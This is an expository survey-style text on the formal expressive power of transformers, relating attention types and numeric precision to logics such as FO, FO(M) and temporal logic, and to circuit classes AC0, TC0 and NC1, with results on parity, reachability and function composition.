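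Transformers work on ordered inputs, since their position vectors and masks give them at least an order and often enough information to do arithmetic on positions. Game and locality proofs about unordered graphs therefore do not apply to them directly. An impossibility proof for a transformer has to account for this positional information, as the circuit proof for parity does. It also has to account for attention's ability to average over the whole input, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

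## Theorems that place one forward pass inside a logic

Most known translations from transformers into logic go through circuits, because a forward pass resembles a circuit, with a fixed number of layers and parallel work within each layer. The resulting logic depends mainly on how attention combines information from many positions and how the model rounds numbers.

### From layers to circuits to formulas

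Merrill and Sabharwal carry out the translation for log-precision transformers. They first represent the forward pass as a graph of components. Each position has one node for its initial vector, plus one node for attention and one for the small network in each layer. A last node computes the answer. In a model with L layers, the longest route from input to answer passes through 2L + 2 nodes, or 66 for a 32-layer model, regardless of the length of the text.

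They then replace each node with a circuit. The circuits have to perform these computations:

- look up the token's vector and add a position vector;
- compute a score for each pair of positions, with matrix multiplications, a dot product and the exponential function;
- add up n weighted value vectors and divide by the sum of the weights;
- apply the small network to one position's vector, and rescale the result;
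- compare one weighted sum with a threshold to get the final answer.

Most of a forward pass can be computed without majority gates. A position's vector has a fixed number of entries with about log n bits each, so a score depends on c log₂ n bits for some constant c, and these bits have only n^c possible settings. A circuit can store a table with one row per setting and look up a row using two levels of "and" and "or" gates. The same method works for the small network and the final comparison.

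The sum over positions depends on all n vectors at once, and a table for it would need exponentially many rows. Majority gates avoid the table by counting. For simplicity, suppose the n numbers are whole numbers of about log n bits, written under each other in binary. A majority gate with some constant inputs can test whether at least k of the n bits in a column are 1. One such gate for each k gives the exact number of ones in the column. There are only about log n columns, and a few more levels of gates add up their totals. Kolaitis and Sengupta identify this averaging step as the reason the circuits are in TC0 and not AC0.

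If each component can be computed by a circuit of depth at most D, the complete circuit has depth at most (2L + 2)D, which does not depend on the length of the text. The circuit's size is polynomial in n.

The circuits must also meet the strict uniformity condition to yield a formula, which means a machine must be able to answer questions about any gate in time proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal add idle gates to the component circuits until all have the same size, a power of two. The machine can then find the component containing gate number i by dropping the last binary digits of i, which divides i by that size. It can work out the gate's type and connections just as quickly. Earlier proofs had also placed log-precision transformers in TC0, but with weaker uniformity. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) traces the sequence from no uniformity condition, to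 circuits that a machine with logarithmic memory can construct, to the log-time condition. Only the last version leads directly to FO(M), because Barrington and colleagues' theorem equates FO(M) with TC0 under that condition.

The result is that every log-precision transformer has an FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer on every string of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal illustrate the logic with the strings aᵐbᵐ, which consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

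Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k).

Here M means "for at least half of the positions". The first two parts require that at least half of the symbols are a's and at least half are b's, so there are equally many of each. The last part requires that no b comes before an a. The sentence is true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, where fewer than half of the symbols are a's, and of baaaabbb, where a b comes before the a's. If M means "for more than half", as elsewhere in this text, the first two parts become ¬Mi b(i) and ¬Mj a(j).

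As a corollary, any transformer covered by the theorem can be replaced by a single integer division, because division is among the hardest problems in FO(M). For each text x, first-order formulas define whole numbers p, q and i such that the model's answer is bit i of ⌊p/q⌋.

The theorem assumes that the width and the weights stay the same for every input length n, and that a machine can compute each position vector in time proportional to log n. It covers masked and unmasked attention, the rescaling of vectors, and models that output a next token. It does not cover a model that appends its own tokens to the input and runs again.

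It is also only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that sentences with quantifiers nested at most two deep are enough for any transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a partial converse by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024), who show that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with the input length. But this requires different weights for each input length, and no real model works that way. Other results that match TC0 exactly rely on filler tokens or loops.

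### More precise numbers do not help

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves the FO(M) bound without any rounding for average-hard attention transformers with rational weights and no rescaling step. The bound therefore does not come only from rounding to log n bits.

The proof represents each number as a fraction of two integers and bounds their length in bits. Adding n fractions requires a common denominator, which can be n times as long as the individual denominators, so each layer can multiply the number of bits by about n. If the position vectors use p bits, the numbers after L layers use at most about p · n^L bits. This is polynomial in n because L is fixed, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits.

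Softmax needs a different argument because the exponential function produces irrational numbers. Chiang approximates the exponential with a power series whose number of terms is proportional to the bits of precision needed. With polynomially many bits, softmax transformers remain in uniform TC0. So do exact softmax transformers whose output always differs from the decision threshold by at least 2^(-p(n)) for some polynomial p. The result doesn't cover exact models with smaller margins, but no physical computer could run them reliably.

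### Attention to a single position

Transformers with unique hard attention, which copies the value from one top-scoring position without averaging, fit into a weaker logic. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) cites a proof by Hao, Angluin and Frank that these transformers can solve only problems in AC0.

Consider a model with one head per layer. After the first layer, a position's vector is determined by at most two input positions, its own and the selected one. After the second layer it is determined by at most four, and after L layers by at most 2^L. That is a constant number of tokens and position numbers, which about log n bits can describe, so tables handle the scores as before. The selection itself is first-order. If ties go to the leftmost position, i selects j exactly when

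∀k (s(i, k) < s(i, j) ∨ (s(i, k) = s(i, j) ∧ j ≤ k)),

where s(i, j) is the score of position j for position i. More heads only increase the constant.

Hao and colleagues allow arbitrary position vectors, including uncomputable ones. The upper bound is therefore FO with every possible relation on position numbers, which corresponds to non-uniform AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this bound is not exact, since Barceló and colleagues found AC0 problems that no transformer of this type can compute.

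Yang and colleagues obtain an exact match by removing the position vectors. In their model, each position can attend only to earlier ones, and this mask is the only source of information about order. Only finitely many different vectors can then occur at any layer. There is one initial vector for each symbol, and each later vector depends on two earlier ones. A typical head looks for the nearest earlier position with some property S and reports whether that position has a property V. In first-order logic this is

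∃j (j < i ∧ S(j) ∧ V(j) ∧ ∀k ((j < k ∧ k < i) → ¬S(k))).

The formula for the carry in binary addition has nearly the same form. Suppose each token contains one bit of each number, with the least significant pair first. A carry arrives at a position exactly when the nearest earlier pair with two equal bits is a pair of ones. A single hard-attention layer can therefore compute every carry at once.

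In the other direction, Yang and colleagues compile formulas into transformers through a small programming language for vectors of truth values. The models compute exactly the queries on strings that FO can express with order but no arithmetic on positions. Formal language theory calls these sets of strings the star-free languages, because they can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the operation "repeat any number of times". For example, the set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because it contains exactly the strings that start with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. The set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free.

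Small changes to the model change the logic:

- Position vectors made of sine waves that repeat after a whole number of positions let the model test remainders, such as whether a position is even. It then computes exactly the AC0 problems that a finite automaton can solve. These include the even-length strings of a's, but not parity.
- If a position may also attend to itself, as in most real models, the model gets weaker. It can no longer distinguish a symbol from two copies of it in a row, and so it loses the set ab, abab, ababab.

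Yang and colleagues also prove that every additional layer adds expressive power. Their example task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k a's in a row once all c's are deleted. A model with k layers can do this for every string, but no model with k − 1 layers can, whatever its width and number of heads. The proof matches layers with the nesting of operators in temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences. Depth plays the role that quantifier rank plays for formulas. The theorem applies only to this type of attention, without position vectors.

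### Constant precision depends on when the model rounds

Published theorems on constant precision seem to disagree because "constant precision" can mean at least two things. A model may round after every addition, or it may compute a sum exactly and round only the result.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) places constant-precision transformers in AC0, using a model by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma that rounds after every addition. In this model, a long sum stops growing. With three significant bits, for example, the numbers after 7 are 8, 10, 12 and 14. Repeatedly adding 1 reaches 8, but the next sum, 9, lies halfway between 8 and 10, and the usual rule rounds it back to 8. Eight ones and a thousand ones therefore have the same sum, so the transformer cannot count them.

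First-order logic is enough for such sums because adding the same number to two running totals and rounding both never reverses their order. Repeating any fixed series of additions therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. The total cannot alternate between two values, as tracking parity would require. Finite automata without this kind of cycling recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the languages that first-order logic with order can define.

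Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume instead that the model computes each average exactly before rounding it. Such a model needs very few bits to decide majority, that is, whether at least half of the symbols are b's. If it rounds down, it only has to check whether the rounded fraction of b's is at least 1/2. AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so the AC0 bound does not apply to this model.

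Their logic for these models is FOC[+;MOD], first-order logic with counting, addition and remainders. It has two kinds of variables. Position variables such as p stand for places in the string. For them, a formula can state that the symbol at p is a, written Qₐ(p), or that p leaves remainder r when divided by m. It cannot state that one position comes before another. Count variables such as x stand for numbers, which a formula can add, multiply by constants and compare. The counting quantifier ∃⁼ˣp φ(p) connects the two kinds and means that exactly x positions satisfy φ. The following sentence is true of the strings with twice as many 1s as 0s:

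∃x ∃y (∃⁼ˣp Q₀(p) ∧ ∃⁼ʸp Q₁(p) ∧ 2x = y).

Chiang and colleagues show that a single round of counting is enough to evaluate any sentence of this logic. We count the positions with certain symbols and remainders, then test the counts with linear equations and inequalities. Whether a sentence is true therefore depends only on how often each symbol occurs at each remainder.

FOC[+;MOD] is an upper bound for unmasked constant-precision transformers whose position vectors repeat periodically, and a lower bound for transformers with unlimited precision. For the lower bound, one attention layer with equal weights computes all the counts, each divided by the text length, and further layers test the linear conditions. However many layers the constant-precision model has, it can't compute anything that requires more than one round of counting.

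No sentence of this logic defines the set of strings aᵐbᵐ. Suppose one did, and let N be a common multiple of all the divisors in it. The sentence would accept N a's followed by N b's. Swapping the first symbol with the one N places later changes no count, because the two positions have the same remainders, so the sentence would also accept the new string, which starts with b. A sentence can express that there are as many a's as b's, but not that all the a's come first. A mask would supply the missing order, but Chiang and colleagues leave the case of masked models open.

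### Exact matches for language models with constant precision

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study a model closer to current practice, with softmax attention, rounding at every step and a mask that lets positions attend only to earlier ones. The model has no position vectors, and its answer comes from an end marker after the text. The matching logic is a small part of FO with order. Its formulas use at most two variables, which they may reuse, and its quantifiers range only over earlier positions. It is equivalent to a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

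The result is an exact match, so transformers must be able to implement this operator even when a head has to spread its weight over so many positions that each weight rounds to zero. Li and Cotterell do this with two layers. Suppose a head can spread its weight over only one position, and the property ψ holds at positions 1, 3 and 5. The table shows how the model computes whether ψ held earlier.

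| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ holds here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: average over earlier positions with ψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked: ψ holds and the first head gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: average over earlier marked positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First or second head gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier positions satisfy ψ and the weights round to zero. But only a bounded number of positions can be marked, so the second head never has this problem. Combining the two heads gives the right answer at every position.

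The logic can express "the text contains an a and, somewhere later, a b", but not "the text contains ab" or even "the last symbol is b". Li and Cotterell also describe it using finite automata that never return to a state they have left. Such an automaton can change state at most a fixed number of times, however long the text it reads.

They tested these predictions by training five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one training run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages inside the logic, but no run did on any language outside it. The best accuracy was 87.7% on the language of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, and 64.8% on recognising the last symbol. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one symbol at a time, reached 100% on every language, so the training data were sufficient.

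The experiments support the theorem's predictions but not necessarily its explanation. The models used 32-bit numbers, and at 500 symbols their attention weights were far too large to round to zero, so in principle they had enough precision to compute things the logic can't express. Their failures may therefore be due more to training than to limits on what the architecture can represent.

At constant precision, unique hard attention is strictly stronger than softmax, because it can always select the nearest suitable position. Average-hard attention is exactly as strong as softmax. With log precision, softmax can compute majorities, which unique hard attention cannot. Which type of attention is stronger therefore depends on the precision.

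Position vectors add predicates to the logic, as they do for hard attention. With constant precision, these vectors take only finitely many values, and each value corresponds to a predicate on positions that formulas can use. Li and Cotterell leave open which predicates the usual encodings provide. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) studies this question for rotary encodings, which rotate attention queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position.

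Other recent work extends the exact matches to more architectures. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) covers heads that attend only to a window of nearby positions, and models that combine them with ordinary heads. Each design matches its own fragment of temporal logic. For example, a head restricted to the previous position can identify the last symbol before the end marker. The paper also notes that the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can change the result, so the summation order is part of the model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives logical characterisations of constant-precision models that process the input and produce the output in separate stacks of layers.

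*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that log-precision transformers exactly match the logic FOC[Attn], with L layers corresponding to sentences of depth L. This would answer a question that Merrill and Sabharwal left open. It would not by itself show which familiar problems these transformers cannot solve, because researchers know much less about FOC[Attn] than about FO(M).

The results so far concern strings, but some transformers take graphs as input. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) gives logics that exactly match what such models can express with floating-point numbers. The strongest of these logics can follow edges for a fixed number of steps and test whether at least a fixed number of vertices have some property. FO can express everything in this logic. These models have no order on the vertices, so the locality proofs for unordered graphs apply to them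 and show that they cannot compute reachability.

### Why majority changes the comparison

The table sorts the main theorems for strings by their assumptions. In every row, the number of layers and the width stay fixed as the text gets longer.

| Attention | Precision | Source of position information | Logic | Result | Can the logic express parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, masked or not | log n bits | any vectors computable in log time | FO(M) | upper bound | yes |
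| unique hard, unmasked | unlimited | arbitrary vectors | FO with all relations on positions | upper bound | no |
| unique hard, masked | unlimited | mask only | FO with order | exact | no |
| softmax, unmasked | constant, exact averages | periodic vectors | FOC[+;MOD] | upper bound | no |
| softmax, masked | constant, every step rounded | mask only | two-variable FO with order, looking back only | exact | no |

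First-order logic (FO) cannot express parity, even with arithmetic, and therefore cannot express reachability. By the same argument, no transformer with unique hard attention, or with softmax attention that rounds after every step, can compute reachability on graphs of every size. This result requires no unproved assumption.

It fails for log-precision transformers. FO(M) can count, so it expresses parity easily:

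∃k (∃⁼ᵏi S(i) ∧ BIT(k, 0)).

FO(M) can define parity by expressing that the number k of ones in the string has 1 as its last binary digit. Deriving a formula for parity from one for reachability therefore produces no contradiction, and so doesn't prove that FO(M) cannot define reachability. The game and locality proofs don't prove this either, because FO(M) also has an order on the positions.

Log-precision transformers can compute averages, which takes them outside FO. The proved gap between FO and FO(LFP) therefore doesn't show what one pass of these transformers lacks. The relevant comparison is between FO(M) and FO(LFP), or equivalently between TC0 and P, and nobody has proved that these differ.

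## What fixed depth provably cannot compute and what rests on conjecture

What we can prove about a query depends on whether the transformer is bounded by FO with arithmetic (AC0) or, for log-precision models, by FO(M) (TC0). The table compares six queries against both logics.

| Query | Outside FO with arithmetic? | Outside FO(M)? | Proved or conjectured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: does a string have an odd number of ones? | yes | no | proved for both |
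| Majority: does a string have more ones than zeros? | yes | no | proved for both |
| Product in A5: does a list of even permutations of five objects leave every object in place? | yes | yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | proved for FO, conjectured for FO(M) |
| Undirected reachability | yes | yes, if TC0 ≠ L | proved for FO, conjectured for FO(M) |
| Directed reachability | yes | yes, if TC0 ≠ NL | proved for FO, conjectured for FO(M) |
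| Horn satisfiability | yes | yes, if TC0 ≠ P | proved for FO, conjectured for FO(M) |

All the results about FO follow from the circuit proof for parity. A circuit for majority would give one for parity, because majority gates can count. The reduction from parity to products in A5 maps each 1 to the permutation that swaps objects 1 and 2 and objects 3 and 4, and each 0 to the identity. The product is the identity exactly when the number of ones is even. The two-row graph that reduces parity to reachability consists of two separate paths, so the reduction works for both directed and undirected graphs. Reachability in turn reduces to Horn satisfiability. The rules are "s holds", "t does not hold", and "y holds if x holds" for each edge from x to y. They contradict each other exactly when there is a path from s to t.

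The conjectures in the last four rows get safer from top to bottom, because TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P. If TC0 ≠ NC1, all four queries are outside FO(M). If TC0 = NC1, the A5 query is in FO(M), but the other three could still be outside it. Horn satisfiability is in FO(M) only if TC0 = P.

### Parity needs counting but not iteration

A circuit of majority gates can compute the parity of an n-bit string with the same depth for every n. Reading the string from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1 takes n steps, but majority gates can count the ones in parallel, as they do in the circuits for attention. For example, the string 1011 passes the tests for at least 1, 2 and 3 ones but fails the test for 4, so it has exactly three. One more level of gates checks whether this number is odd.

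FO cannot express parity because it cannot count far enough. Adding majority to FO provides the counting without repeating any step, and averaging does this for transformers. Chen, Peng and Wu note in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that two layers with softmax attention can solve parity, although Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with hard attention cannot. A query outside FO may therefore still be easy for a transformer that can average.

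*Arithmetic, First-Order Logic, and Counting Quantifiers* (Schweikardt, 2018) reviews proofs that FO with arithmetic can count sets of up to (log n)^c elements for any fixed c, but not sets of up to n^ε elements for any ε > 0. With c = 2, for example, one formula can determine the parity of any million-bit string with at most about 400 ones. The proof that FO with arithmetic cannot compute parity must therefore use strings with many ones.

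### Path length and circuit depth

The reduction from parity shows that AC0 circuits cannot decide reachability in general, but it implies little about short paths, because it turns a string of n bits into a graph with paths of n edges. In 1989 Ajtai proved that these circuits also cannot decide whether there is a path of at most k edges if k grows with the size of the graph, however slowly.

Chen, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity*, determined almost exactly how large the circuits must be. For a graph with n vertices, a circuit of depth d needs at least

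n^(c · k^(1/d) / d)

gates, where c is a positive constant and k is at most n^(1/5). They also prove a somewhat weaker bound for longer paths.

A simple construction nearly matches this bound. In one round, the circuit checks every pair of vertices for a path of at most t edges by trying all possible sequences of vertices in between. Each round takes two levels of gates and about n^(t+1) gates. The pairs that pass become the edges of a new graph, which the next round searches in the same way. After r rounds, the circuit has found every pair connected by a path of at most t^r edges. Several choices of t and r cover paths of up to 64 edges.

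| Rounds | Edges per round | Circuit depth | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | n⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | n⁹ |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | n⁵ |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | n³ |

The last row is the doubling rule, which has depth 2 log₂ k. Polynomial-size circuits of and/or/not gates need depth at least proportional to log k / log log k, so a much shallower circuit would have to be far larger. Benjamin Rossman closed the gap between this lower bound and doubling for very short paths, with k at most log log n. Closing it for all k would prove that reachability is outside NC1, which is an open problem.

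The proof uses graphs built from formulas that alternate between "or" and "and". An "or" becomes several parallel paths, and an "and" of u parts becomes u segments in series. With d levels of "and", every path from s to t has u^d edges. Chen, Oliveira and colleagues then fix and merge input bits at random, which simplifies the circuit but keeps enough of the formula intact that the circuit can no longer compute it.

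An AC0-type transformer corresponds to circuits with a fixed depth and a fixed size exponent. The lower bound therefore gives a single distance k, which does not grow with the graph, at which the model must fail on large enough graphs. Because the constant c is not explicit, the theorem does not give this distance for any particular model. It also does not apply to log-precision transformers, whose circuits contain majority gates.

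### Five objects and Barrington's theorem

The group A5 consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input to the A5 query is a list of n of these permutations, and the answer is yes if applying them in order returns every object to its starting position.

This query is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each combination is a lookup in a 60-by-60 table, and 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Non-Regular Languages and Uniformity*, use the same pairwise method to compute products in any fixed finite set with an associative multiplication.

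David Barrington proved in 1986 that the query is also as hard as anything in NC1. He converted every circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and chooses one of two permutations of five objects. If the circuit outputs 1, the product of the chosen permutations is a particular five-cycle, which moves all five objects around a single loop. If the circuit outputs 0, the product leaves every object in place.

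For example, to compute x ∧ y, let α be the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 and β the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. The instructions are "apply α if x = 1", "apply β if y = 1", "undo α if x = 1" and "undo β if y = 1".

| x | y | Permutations applied, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | nothing moves |
| 1 | 0 | α, α⁻¹ | nothing moves |
| 0 | 1 | β, β⁻¹ | nothing moves |
| 1 | 1 | α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹ | 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1 |

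If x and y are outputs of other gates, the lists of instructions that compute them replace α and β. For "not", one extra permutation at the end undoes the five-cycle, so a 1 now leaves everything in place and a 0 produces a five-cycle. Renaming the objects turns any five-cycle into any other, so each list can be made to produce the five-cycle that the next gate needs. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not".

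The list for an "and" gate contains each of its two inputs' lists twice, so it is at most four times as long as the longer of them. A circuit of depth D therefore gives a list of about 4^D permutations. If D is c log₂ n, the length is about n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

Barrington's construction needs permutations of at least five objects. With four, nesting the pattern "apply, apply, undo, undo" a few times always leaves every object in place, and TC0 circuits can compute products of these permutations.

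Each permutation in the list depends on only one input bit. A TC0 circuit family for the A5 query would therefore yield TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1. So the query is in FO(M) if and only if TC0 = NC1. If the two classes differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can track five shuffled objects through lists of every length. This also makes the query a popular test for trained models.

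### Reachability and the classes above NC1

Reachability along paths that never branch is complete for L. Barrington and Immerman reduce it to undirected reachability with a short first-order formula. They keep an edge from x to y only if x is not t and the edge is the only one leaving x:

A(x, y) ≡ E(x, y) ∧ x ≠ t ∧ ∀z (E(x, z) → z = y).

They then drop the direction of the remaining edges by joining x and y whenever A(x, y) or A(y, x) holds.

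This could fail only if dropping the directions connected s to t without a directed path between them. Suppose the connected piece of the new graph that contains t has m vertices. Connecting m vertices takes at least m − 1 edges. Each vertex has at most one outgoing edge, and t has none, so the piece has exactly m − 1 edges and no cycles. Following the arrows from any vertex in the piece therefore leads to t.

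Undirected reachability is thus at least as hard as every problem in L, and Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that it is in L. Undirected reachability is therefore outside FO(M) exactly when TC0 ≠ L. Directed reachability is complete for NL and Horn satisfiability is complete for P, which gives the last two conditions in the table.

No one had proved any of these conditions as of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey. Schweikardt points out that complexity theorists have not even proved that TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time.

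Known lower bounds for circuits with majority gates are far too weak to settle what fixed-depth transformers can compute. The best ones, as Chen, Peng and Wu report, show that some problems on inputs of length n need n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires at depth d, for a constant c > 1, which is only slightly more than n. The usual simulation of a single attention layer takes about n² wires because it compares every pair of positions.

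Better lower bounds also face a known obstacle. Most proofs of circuit lower bounds identify a property that many functions have but no function in the circuit class has, and that can be checked efficiently from a full list of a function's values. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich call such proofs "natural". As Libkin and Nurmonen explain in *Counting and Locality over Finite Structures*, a natural proof that separates TC0 from NP would also show that TC0 circuits cannot compute good pseudo-random number generators, but most cryptographers believe that they can.

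One separation holds without any conjecture. Uniform TC0 is contained in L, and machines with polynomial memory can solve problems that machines with logarithmic memory cannot. One such problem is deciding whether a statement such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …" is true, where each variable stands for true or false. No log-precision transformer with fixed weights can do this for statements of every length. But this problem is probably much harder than anything in P, so we can't infer anything about reachability from its difficulty.

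### Counting with less than full order and arithmetic

If one takes the order or the multiplication out of FO(M), it becomes possible to prove that the remaining logic cannot express reachability.

Logics that count also cannot define transitive closure on structures without an order, by the same locality argument about degrees in a chain. Libkin and Nurmonen describe how far researchers have extended this result towards ordered structures. It still holds if formulas can also use a "next element" relation, a balanced binary tree on the elements, or any other relation in which each element has a bounded number of links.

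They still cannot do so with an order that has some ties, even if only a few pairs of elements share a place. The number of tied pairs must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as log log n. *Lower Bounds for Invariant Queries in Logics with Counting*, by Libkin and Wong, gives a simple direct proof for these orders. But the positions in a text have no ties, and the method does not work for orders without ties because no graphs have the two properties the proof needs.

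Ruhl (1999), in *Counting and Addition cannot Express Deterministic Transitive Closure*, proves that FO with counting quantifiers, the full order and addition, but not multiplication, cannot express reachability along paths that never branch. His proof uses a complicated game, but Schweikardt found a short proof.

It uses graphs whose vertices are the numbers from 0 to N, with an edge from u to u + R for a fixed step size R. For N = 15, the path from 0 reaches 15 when R = 3 (0 → 3 → 6 → 9 → 12 → 15) but stops at 12 when R = 4. There is a path from 0 to N exactly when R divides N.

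Suppose a formula with counting and addition expressed reachability. The proof then takes three steps:

- Replace every E(u, v) in the formula with u + R = v. The result is a formula about numbers alone that expresses "R divides N".
- Remove the counting quantifiers. Schweikardt proves that they add nothing when formulas can mention only numbers, order and addition.
- Use the remaining formula to express "only 1 and N divide N", which says that N is prime.

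A theorem of Ginsburg and Spanier implies that the set of numbers N for which a first-order sentence with addition holds has a pattern that eventually repeats with a fixed period. The primes have no such pattern, so the original formula cannot exist.

Multiplication makes reachability on these graphs easy to express, since "R divides N" is ∃z (R × z = N). Ruhl's theorem therefore depends on the logic lacking multiplication. FO(M), the upper bound for log-precision transformers, includes multiplication, so the theorem doesn't limit these transformers and isn't evidence that reachability is outside FO(M).

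The swapping argument that rules out the strings aᵐbᵐ is enough to show that FOC[+;MOD], the logic that Chiang and colleagues use for models with constant precision and exact averages, cannot express whether a graph has a path from s to t. A graph with n vertices can be written as a string by listing its adjacency matrix row by row, with n chosen to be a multiple of every divisor in the logical sentence. If one graph's only edge runs from s to t and another's runs from a different vertex u to t, the 1s for these edges are a multiple of n places apart. Both strings therefore have the same number of each symbol at positions with any given remainder, so the sentence has the same truth value on both. This means the logic cannot express even whether there is an edge from s to t. It fails because it cannot match positions, before any iteration is needed.

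### An unconditional bound for masked transformers

Transformers may be weaker than TC0, so it may be possible to prove limits on them even though proving anything about TC0 is difficult. Chen, Peng and Wu proved such a limit for decoders, which are transformers with the mask that language models use.

Their task, sequential function composition, gives the model L lookup tables z₁, …, z_L, a starting value z₀ and a list of selectors w₁, …, w_{L−1}. The answer is i_L, where

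i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1}).

For example, let L = 2, z₀ = 3 and w₁ = 2, and let entry 3 of the first table be 7. The answer is the entry for the pair (2, 7) in the second table. The task is hard because of the order of the prompt. The table needed last, z_L, comes first, followed by the other tables in reverse order, the starting value, and finally a single token with all the selectors. Because of the mask, the positions that hold a table cannot receive any information about which entry the model will need.

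The proof bounds how much information can move between parts of the text. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the number of entries per head, and p the number of bits per entry. When a later token attends to an earlier table, each head returns the table's contribution to the weighted average. Together, the heads return at most 2Hdp bits, however long the table is.

With one table and one layer, the last token has to attend to the table before it has any information about the starting value. It receives at most 2Hdp bits about the table, and these must be enough to produce the right entry for every possible starting value. A table of m entries with m possible values each contains m log₂ m bits, so the model fails on some table if 2Hdp is smaller than that. For example, 2Hdp is 131,072 for a layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, while a table with 10,000 entries contains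 about 132,900 bits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), had already shown that a single layer cannot compose two functions when their domain is too large for it.

With more layers, the information a later token receives in one layer can improve its queries to earlier tokens in the next. Chen, Peng and Wu model this as a conversation in which each player holds one part of the prompt. In every round, the players send everything they know to the players who hold earlier parts. Those players reply with a limited number of bits and then forget the request, because the mask stops information from passing from later tokens to earlier ones.

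The proof shows, layer by layer, that many versions of the unread tables remain consistent with all the replies and that many intermediate values remain possible. The forgetting is essential because as long as the later players cannot tell which version of a table is in the prompt, neither their requests nor the replies from other tables can depend on it. After L layers, there are still two versions of z_L that differ in an entry the model may need. The last token has received the same messages in both cases, so the model gives the same answer to both and is wrong on at least one.

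The theorem states that no decoder with L layers can solve the task with L tables if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

A transformer with one more layer, L + 1 in total, and one head per layer can solve the task by looking up one value after another at the last token. The width it needs grows only like a power of log n.

A fixed-depth decoder whose width grows only like a power of log n therefore cannot perform this task for every number of tables. A decoder with L layers already fails with L tables once the prompt is long enough. This limit on iteration is proved for log-precision decoders without any conjecture about TC0, but it doesn't separate TC0 from larger classes. For any fixed number of tables, the task is in plain FO with arithmetic, because a formula can use one quantifier for each intermediate value. When the number of tables grows, the proof still depends on the mask and the narrow width,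 which TC0 circuits lack.

The bound is also very weak at realistic lengths. For L = 2 the exponent is 1/256, so the right-hand side reaches 2 only when the prompt has 2²⁵⁶ tokens. For 32 layers the exponent is 1/2¹²⁸. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but not that any real model is close to it.

Far fewer layers are enough without the mask. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, so all positions can read the selectors in the first layer. Later layers combine lookups by doubling, which means the model needs at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. For 1,024 tables that is 21 layers, while a narrow decoder needs 1,025 on long enough prompts.

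A similar lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen, Peng and Wu show this by simulating symmetric circuits, in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. AND, OR, majority and parity gates are all symmetric. An encoder with 6L layers and width Hdp proportional to (s/n)² can simulate any symmetric circuit with depth L and s wires. Each head fetches one input of a gate. If a gate has too many inputs for one position, several positions compute partial sums, and another head averages them. Further layers look up the gate's output for that total.

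A proof that 18-layer encoders need width n^ε for some problem would imply that depth-3 symmetric circuits need about n^(1 + ε/2) wires for it. No comparable bound is known for these circuits, even when the number of wires is only proportional to n.

The simulation uses different weights at different positions, whereas real encoders share their weights across all positions. One can prove a lower bound for real encoders by constructing an artificial problem that no machine with so short a description can solve quickly. Such a problem would provide no insight into attention, and it would still be unknown whether fixed-depth encoders can compute reachability.

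## What a fixed number of layers can do at finite length and finite precision

A real model has a limited context window (256k tokens in an example from Kolaitis and Sengupta), so the number of possible inputs is finite. First-order logic (FO) can define any finite set of strings by using one sentence to specify the length and every symbol of each string, then joining these sentences with "or". The same method works for finite sets of graphs. FO can therefore express every query at a fixed input length, including reachability, parity and the A5 query, so no inexpressibility theorem applies.

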